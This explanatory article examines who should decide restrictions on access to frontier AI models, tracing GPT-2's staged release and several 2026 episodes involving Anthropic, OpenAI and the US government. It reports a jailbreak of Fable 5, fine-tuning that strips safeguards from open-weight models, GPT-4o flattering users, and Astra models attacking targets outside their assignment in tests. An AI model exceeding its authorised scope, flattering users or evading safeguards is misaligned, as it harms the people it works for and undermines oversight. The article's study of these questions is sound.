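# Democratic authority and published risk assessments in decisions to restrict access to powerful AI models

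## What it means to restrict access to an AI model

An access restriction is any decision by a company or government that keeps some people from using an AI model or some of its capabilities. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, learned during training on text, images or other data. The developer that trains a model decides who may use it and in what form. It can keep the model for its own staff, run it as a service, or publish the weights so that anyone can download a copy. Governments can also restrict access by requiring a licence, or by ordering a developer to hold back a model or withdraw one already in use.

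Developers restrict access to AI models both to prevent misuse and for commercial reasons. Developers and officials worry most about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because criminals can exploit skills that also have ordinary uses. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help people repair it or attack it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, wrote that some large laboratories had closed their models because of competition as well as fear of misuse. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warned that overly restrictive policies could centralise power and stifle research, while careless ones could permanently spread dangerous models across the world. By 2026 governments were also acting to restrict access,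 and one order took a released model offline worldwide.

### The range of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) examines systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as refusals learned in training, filters on requests and answers, and checks on accounts.

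| Who can use the model | What they can do | What the developer can still monitor, change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Whatever the developer allows | Everything; outsiders may not know that the model exists |
| Vetted partners | Whatever their agreement allows | Use, safeguards and access, if the model stays on the developer's servers; little, if partners hold the files |
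| The public, through a website or app | Type requests and read answers | Use, safeguards, model version and access |
| Customers, through an API | Send requests from their own software, sometimes train the model further | Activity by account, number of requests, safeguards and access |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Run, copy, study and modify the model | Later versions only |
| Anyone, with training data and code as well | Also study how the developer built the model | Later versions only |

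Across this range, the developer's control drops most sharply when the model leaves its servers. While the model is still there, every request passes through equipment that the developer controls, so it can log use, tighten a filter, block a customer or replace the model. Vetting users does not give the same control. Stability AI launched the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 as a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the launch. Solaiman considers vetting a useful barrier but an unreliable one for downloadable files, because researchers share within their circles. A trusted-access programme, which gives a model or its riskier capabilities only to vetted users, is therefore much easier to enforce on the developer's own machines.

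A single scale from closed to open also doesn't fully describe access to a model. Kembery and colleagues say an access decision determines which groups get which style of access to which parts of a model. The styles include sampling (sending requests and reading answers), inspecting the model's internals, fine-tuning (further training on new data) and modifying the model. They object that calling access a spectrum can suggest that what people can do with a model grows evenly with each step, which may not be true. An outside safety researcher may need to inspect weights that most of the public has no use for, and a company may offer a model to everyone but limit its hacking abilities to a few vetted users.

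### Why published weights are different

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In August, it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two releases and notes that OpenAI could not reverse the second in the same way, since people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. A developer can stop offering the files, which makes a model harder to get, but existing copies keep working.

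An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can release a closed model's parameters at any time but cannot take them back afterward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so the admission runs against the company's commercial interest.

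Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Users who run a model themselves can switch off any filter that came with it. Refusals learned in training are harder to remove because they are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of altered text models with disabled safeguards already exist, and altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so technical defences can only aim to make removal laborious. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also erode safeguards, even when the user doesn't intend it.

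Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and one on gpt-oss in which it did not work.

How much this matters depends on what the open model can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. That gap is narrow, but it comes from a single test run by the developer. But the largest models need costly computers to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the added misuse of frontier models.

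Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can check a developer's claims and study a model's internals, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model to their language when its developer has no commercial reason to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one way to assess such a release, which is to consider its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with existing models and tools.

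Irreversibility is a good reason to think carefully before publishing weights, but it does not prove that they should stay private, because waiting also has lasting effects. Kembery and colleagues point out that control may become entrenched in a few hands, and that waiting may mean missing safety research when it would be most useful, while models are still fairly harmless. Seger and colleagues accept most of the case for openness in ordinary software but still recommend that developers keep some highly capable models closed, "at least initially". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and on context, which would replace one irrevocable choice with several smaller ones.

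### A company's refusal and a state's ban

A company needs no special legal power to withhold its own model. The law generally lets a firm keep a product to itself or choose its customers, within limits such as competition and discrimination law. The company may later change its mind, and its refusal doesn't stop a rival from releasing something similar. Whether the decision is legitimate is a harder question. Legitimacy means having the right to decide for others, which is different from deciding well. A handful of firms may choose sensibly who gets a powerful tool and still have no mandate from the people who go without it. Solaiman makes a version of this point about vetting, since an organisation gains power by picking the users.

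A state that forbids release overrides a developer that wanted to go ahead. Officials need a law that gives them this power, and the developer can ask whether that law covers the case and whether a court can set the order aside. A ban can reach every developer in the country, including careless ones that would never restrict themselves. This is the main reason Seger and colleagues want governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high, through licensing, liability, fines or other penalties. They also call for immediate work on whether such measures are legally feasible. A state can abuse this power in ways that a single company refusing a customer cannot, for instance by favouring some firms or blocking uses it dislikes.

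In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a company or a government decided to restrict a model. A company may hold a model back because officials have asked it to, or because it expects a ban. The decision is then formally the company's, and a user who wants to object has trouble finding out who actually made it.

### Two meanings of "democratic"

Technology companies often say they are "democratising" AI when they make it available to more people. Meta used the term when it gave AI researchers access to a large language model. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and co-authors, identifies four meanings of the word: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and wider influence over how society governs it. The paper adds that these goals sometimes conflict. For access decisions, the important distinction is between wide access to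 AI and public control over decisions about AI.

Researchers who write about democratising AI tend to mean widening access to it. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on natural language processing and machine learning that mentioned democratising the technology. Three quarters of them stated no goal for doing so, and the goals stated in the rest were mainly to increase access and use, particularly by people without expertise.

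*What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* (Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues) argues that democracy consists in fair and equal procedures for deciding matters of public concern, so a firm that releases its model has not democratised anything until the public has a say. The paper gives the example of a toy laboratory kit containing uranium, which American parents could buy for their children in the 1950s. Rules later ended such sales, and few people would call that a loss for democracy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) likewise holds that democratising AI requires democratic governance.

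Public control over a model can conflict with wide access to it. Suppose a parliament holds public hearings on a model that designs drug molecules, learns that the same ability can design poisons, and votes to limit the model to licensed laboratories. Public control has worked as it should, and fewer people can use the model. If the company instead publishes the weights before the vote, access becomes as wide as possible, but parliament loses the power to decide who can use the model, because no law can recall the copies.

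Tse and colleagues defend open weights by arguing that open release gives more people real influence over how developers build, test and govern AI. Citizens can hardly control what no outsider can examine, but this influence goes to people with the skill and computers to use it, each acting separately. Their work may improve public debate about a model, but it cannot replace a collective decision on whether to release it.

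### GPT-2 and the start of the argument

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It had been trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write unusually coherent passages. AI researchers normally published their models along with their papers, but OpenAI published the paper and a much smaller version with 117 million parameters. It withheld the larger versions out of concern that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk.

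Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews, reconstructs the decision to restrict access to GPT-2. The decision grew out of staff playing with the model. One senior employee remembered generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and alarming colleagues with the results. Staff were unsure how dangerous GPT-2 was. They also wanted to set a precedent while the stakes were low, and to act before Google researchers released the similar systems they were working on in the usual way.

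OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, an approach it called staged release. It published a medium version in May 2019, a large one in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report, explained that the intervals left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported that readers in a Cornell survey had given the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, and it cited the small difference as a reason to go ahead. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that fine-tuned versions could write extremist propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. It is therefore unclear whether the delay prevented harm or there was little harm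 to prevent.

The plan also depended on people OpenAI did not control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that several outside researchers replicated the work in whole or in part during 2019. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". GPT-2 mattered more as a precedent, since Solaiman found that closed and limited release of language models became more common after it.

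### The parts of an access decision

Any access decision has six parts: authority, public participation, evidence, publication, scope and review. OpenAI had the authority to restrict GPT-2 because it owned the model. Public participation was limited, since the company talked with outside groups and invited debate but its staff made the decision. Its evidence came from its partners' studies and its own work on detecting machine-written text. It published the main findings, which let outsiders dispute them.

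The scope of a restriction is which people and capabilities it covers, and for how long. OpenAI's restriction lasted nine months and did not cover the smaller versions of its model, but it kept the full model from many researchers who wanted to study its risks. Shevlane found that OpenAI put preventing the model's spread ahead of research access when the two conflicted, and that many researchers objected.

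Those who objected to OpenAI's decision had nowhere to take their objection, because OpenAI reviewed the decision itself, on a timetable it had set. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing their access after reporting something unflattering.

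## How access was decided in 2026

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government restricted access to a series of new frontier models, mostly because of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limited the first one on its own initiative. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two more, and OpenAI held back its next model at the White House's request. In September OpenAI chose to restrict one model and shelve another. Much of what the public knows comes from the companies, or from officials and employees who spoke anonymously to reporters, and their accounts conflict on several points.

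### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to chosen partners. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected such abilities to spread before long and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare (quoted in Willison, 2026).

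Anthropic named this trusted-access programme Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organisations joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

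The evidence for the restriction came from Anthropic's own tests. The company published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, and a long account of how the model found and repaired real flaws. Outsiders could read this evidence, but only those with access to the model, such as the partners, could repeat the tests. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That figure supports the claim that the model was unusually good at finding flaws. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a general release would have caused, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

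On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including power, water, telecommunications and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Engadget, *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*). Choosing partners this way directs help to where a single attack would do the most damage, but a small utility or hospital has to rely on its software suppliers being included.

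US officials also had an informal say in who got access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Citing the Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan say Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The longer list still damaged trust between Anthropic and the security agencies, according to the Post.

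Foreign governments and businesses pressed for access so they could check their own software. Anthropic chose the partners, and rejected applicants had no outside body to appeal to. The company said it would not offer such abilities widely until it had "highly robust safeguards". Months later, it still restricted access to the most powerful models in this line. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which includes a history of the line, describes access to the later Mythos 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

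### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the planned Fable release several times and that officials had not objected.

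Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. Herrera and Nolan report that the officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

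The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company received on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. A source on Anthropic's side also told Herrera and Nolan that the government had not raised this concern before its ultimatum.

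At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He used export controls, a legal power to require a licence before goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. The order was an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for the exports described. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this use of the power unprecedented. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report.

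The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., though Anthropic's other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

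Reporters described the letter's reasons differently. Bloomberg reported that the letter gave no basis for why the restriction was necessary, although Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. According to a Reuters report carried in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he noted a risk of such use by China, Russia or other countries of concern. The reports are compatible if Lutnick named the danger without explaining the evidence for it. That would also fit Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in which the company complained that the letter gave no specific details and that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

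### Three accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that the administration issued the order reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with an earlier dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, in which the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the administration would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

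Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to Fable's safeguards. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Both reports rest on unnamed sources, but if they are right, Amazon's finding was only part of the reason, and fixing the safeguards could not have resolved all of the officials' concerns.

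Anthropic argued that the reported bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its statement on 12 June, it said that the technique had exposed a few known, minor vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Its fuller account on 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result.

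Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It doubted that any developer could make safeguards that nobody could bypass, so it argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

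More than 100 security experts sided with Anthropic on the technical question in an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, published on Sunday 14 June and led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They argued that the bypass had opened up only defensive work and that competing models, including a downloadable Chinese one, could do the same. In an interview for Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that, of Anthropic's models, only Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, both limited to vetted users, could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks.

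Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Her view carries more weight than that of a critic relying on news coverage, even though Anthropic gave her the report. But she and the signatories were judging what the bypass revealed, and their argument would not address a fear that a hostile group already had access to Mythos.

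### How access came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Two days later four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. They asked what tests had supported the order, whether other available models had the same capability, what criteria would govern its removal and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). At a later budget hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

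On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) noted that the letter changed nothing for Fable 5 and that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The model with fewer safeguards returned first because officials had approved its users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) compared this to Anthropic's own approach in the spring.

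Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane, puts the shutdown at 18 days. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, counts 19 days from the order to the return of access. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests in ordinary programming.

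Anthropic added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick issued the order.

In return for the removal of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic also promised selected government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. The government and the company settled these terms in private. The Atlantic Council points out that many export restrictions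 come with a public explanation, but this agreement left the next company without clear guidance.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of who approved it

On 24 June, twelve days after the Fable order, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff that its next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners at the federal government's request. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, The Information reported. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability.

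The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations, a number reported by Quartz (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose their names or types. Everyone else had to wait, including companies and security workers who had given no sign that they would misuse the model.

OpenAI published test results and a system card. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that Sol, the most powerful of three versions, had found flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below "Critical", a risk threshold for cyber abilities in its safety framework. It said it was phasing the release partly because such tests can't capture every way people might use a model. OpenAI did not want government control of access to become the "long-term default", because that would keep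 useful tools from defenders and other users.

Accounts differ on whether the government approved access or only gave advice. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it shared customers' names with the government and received feedback. OpenAI's description sounds milder than Altman's memo, though the same article says the government had approved the first customers. CAISI did more testing, and on 7 July a source said the administration had given a "green light" for general release. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely the companies' decision. The official cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out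 mandatory federal licensing of model releases.

The denial may be legally correct, since OpenAI itself described the arrangement as voluntary, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI felt free to refuse. The same administration had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models, and one person familiar with that order had told Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House." Lutnick also used the language of approval when he lifted the Fable order, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In that case, though, a licence requirement had been in place.

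OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but didn't describe them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, 2026). The public therefore can't tell whether the delay made the model safer. Altman welcomed government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

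Critics thought the process was not yet understandable or fair. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal licensing system without consistent rules, and that others pointed to the lack of published criteria or any way to appeal. A company left out of the preview could not easily find out whether OpenAI or the government had excluded it.

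### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra after deciding that it had crossed the Critical threshold for cyber abilities, which GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed below. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, described it as the company's first model at that level. OpenAI still released the model, starting on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and promising access within days to paying ChatGPT users and API customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI planned to relax those limits for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

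Most customers could therefore use Astra for other work, which Glasswing had not allowed with Mythos Preview. The arrangement depends on safeguards that separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. OpenAI itself decided which requests were dangerous, and a security researcher who needed the blocked abilities would have to ask the company for them.

Outside evidence about Astra's risks became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began, when The Next Web reported on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute had tested a pre-release version in simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the filters were off, these figures don't measure how often the public version would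 behave this way, but they show a marked increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release, planned for October, of a successor called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Reuters summary, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Earlier restrictions had mainly aimed to keep dangerous abilities away from people who might misuse them. Vetting customers would help less here, because a model that exceeds its instructions can cause harm even when its user is trustworthy. Nobody lost a model they were already using. Outsiders had little basis for challenging the decision because it rested on internal tests.

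The table sets the four episodes side by side.

| | Mythos Preview (April) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | GPT-5.6 (June to July) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic, in consultation with US agencies | The Commerce Department; Anthropic shut out all users in order to comply | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices, which reportedly approved customers; the White House denies approving releases | OpenAI |
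| Evidence | Anthropic's own tests | Amazon's report of a bypass; reportedly also suspicions about Chinese access | OpenAI's tests and government testing | OpenAI's tests; UK government tests of Astra |
| What the public could read | System card and an account of the flaws found | Anthropic's statements and press reports of the letters; no detailed government evidence | System card and test results; no details of the changes made | OpenAI's explanation for Astra and reports of the UK tests; press reports about GPT-6.1 Astra |
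| Who went without | Everyone except about 50 organisations, later about 200 | All users of both models | Everyone except about 20 organisations | Most users, for Astra's full cyber abilities; the public, for GPT-6.1 Astra |
| How long | No general release of Mythos Preview; later Mythos models also limited | 14 days for approved users of Mythos 5; 18 or 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days | No fixed end for Astra's cyber limits; planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
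| Who could object | Applicants, to Anthropic only | Anthropic, in talks with officials; members of Congress and experts, by letter | OpenAI, in talks with officials; customers had no known appeal | Customers, to OpenAI only |

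## Arguments for and against democratic control

Under democratic control, the people affected by access decisions would authorise the rules for those decisions, usually through elected representatives, without having to vote on every model. They could also change the rules or replace whoever applies them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of defending democracy. The instrumental defense is that democracy produces better outcomes than other ways of making decisions, and the intrinsic defense is that democratic decision-making is valuable in itself. If companies made excellent decisions about access to powerful AI models, only the instrumental case for public control would weaken.

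### A say for people who bear the risk

Releasing or withholding a powerful model can seriously harm people who had no part in the decision. Criminals might use a released model to attack a hospital, harming its patients. A small water company without access to a model might miss flaws in its software that the model would have found, putting its customers at risk. If people should have a say in serious risks that others impose on them, then these people should have a say in access decisions.

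*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as failing on "non-domination", or freedom from other people's unchecked power, because the people affected by a release cannot contest it. In *Democracy, Public Equality and Modern State*, Christiano (2015) grounds democracy in public equality, roughly the idea that institutions should treat everyone's interests as equally important in a way that everyone can see. On that view, a company that weighs strangers' interests in private does not treat them as equals, however carefully it does so.

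The moral premise needs a limit, though. A new supermarket can ruin a local grocer, but few people think the grocer should get a vote on whether it opens. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that power must meet stricter demands as the stakes rise, and the strictest when some people use it to govern others. A model that can break into hospital systems plausibly raises the stakes enough to justify democratic control, unlike a slightly better translation tool.

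The argument that people affected by a decision should have a say in it supports a shared say over general rules, rather than a veto for each person. If everyone had a veto, people at risk could block every release and people who lost access could block every restriction. The argument leaves open how to include people in other countries, whom a national legislature does not represent.

### What counts as an acceptable risk

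Whether to restrict access to a model depends partly on how much risk to accept in return for its benefits, and on who should bear that risk. Evidence about what the model can do does not settle those questions, so expertise alone is not enough to make the decision. For example, Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 improved security but also blocked some harmless programming requests. Engineers can measure both effects, but deciding whether the added security is worth the lost work requires a value judgement.

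Choosing users involves the same kind of judgement. Suppose a company decides to give a dangerous model first to credible defenders of the common good. An American company may think of the firms that run infrastructure for American consumers, while a citizen of a smaller country may think first of her own government's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had to make choices like this for Project Glasswing, without criteria that anyone else had agreed to.

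Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In his view, someone who knows the right answer still has to justify having authority over others.

Value judgements matter less when the evidence strongly favours one option. If a restriction barely inconveniences users and very probably prevents a mass poisoning, people with quite different values will agree to it. Even when a decision does depend on value judgements, that doesn't by itself mean the public must make it. A company could survey people's values and follow the results, though it would also be free to ignore them.

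### Companies without a mandate

Lazar asks three questions about any use of power: what it is for, how it is exercised, and who has the right to exercise it. A good purpose answers only the first. In the lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he adds that a favourable balance of costs and benefits cannot justify governing people, because the right to govern must come from the governed community through democratic procedures. His example is the Oversight Board that reviews Facebook's decisions about users' posts. The company itself chose to create the board, so the board has no more authority to govern than the company had.

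Critics argue that AI developers govern when they set and enforce the rules for a technology that others depend on, and that they lack legitimacy because nobody has authorised them to do so. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes this as public authority in practice, without the usual public authorisation. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) criticises Anthropic's "constitution", the document that sets out principles for its Claude models, on similar grounds. Publishing the principles makes them transparent, but the public still has not authorised them. Commercial interests make the problem worse, since a company may release a model early to win customers or withhold one to keep an advantage over its rivals.

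The weakest step in the argument for democratic control is the claim that companies govern people by restricting access to their models. A shop that refuses to sell something does not govern its customers, because they can go elsewhere. In June, security experts argued that competing models could do what Fable 5 did, which suggests that people without it had alternatives. The claim is more plausible when only one or two companies have a capability that others need to defend themselves, as Anthropic said was the case with Mythos Preview.

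*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) sets out the case for leaving control with developers. They often know more than anyone else about a model's training, test results and warning signs, and they can act before a dangerous ability spreads. This is a good reason to let developers pause a release and to require them to test, but a weaker reason to give them final authority, because a regulator can demand the same information. The paper also expresses doubt that a developer can judge whether a particular use is acceptable in a particular business.

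On 10 June, two days before the Fable order, Anthropic proposed that the US government have legal authority to block models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026), including biological weapons, major cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. The proposal suggests that at least one leading developer does not think its own judgement is enough. But an established company may also benefit from rules that smaller rivals find harder to meet.

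### Correcting mistakes

Anyone who makes decisions about new models will sometimes be wrong. Decision-makers who must give reasons, answer challenges and risk losing their posts have more incentive to find and fix their errors, so accountable bodies should do better over time. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) defends democracy in general along these lines. Elections make it less damaging to society to remove widely disliked leaders, and in well-designed institutions, officials' independence between elections can lead to better-informed decisions.

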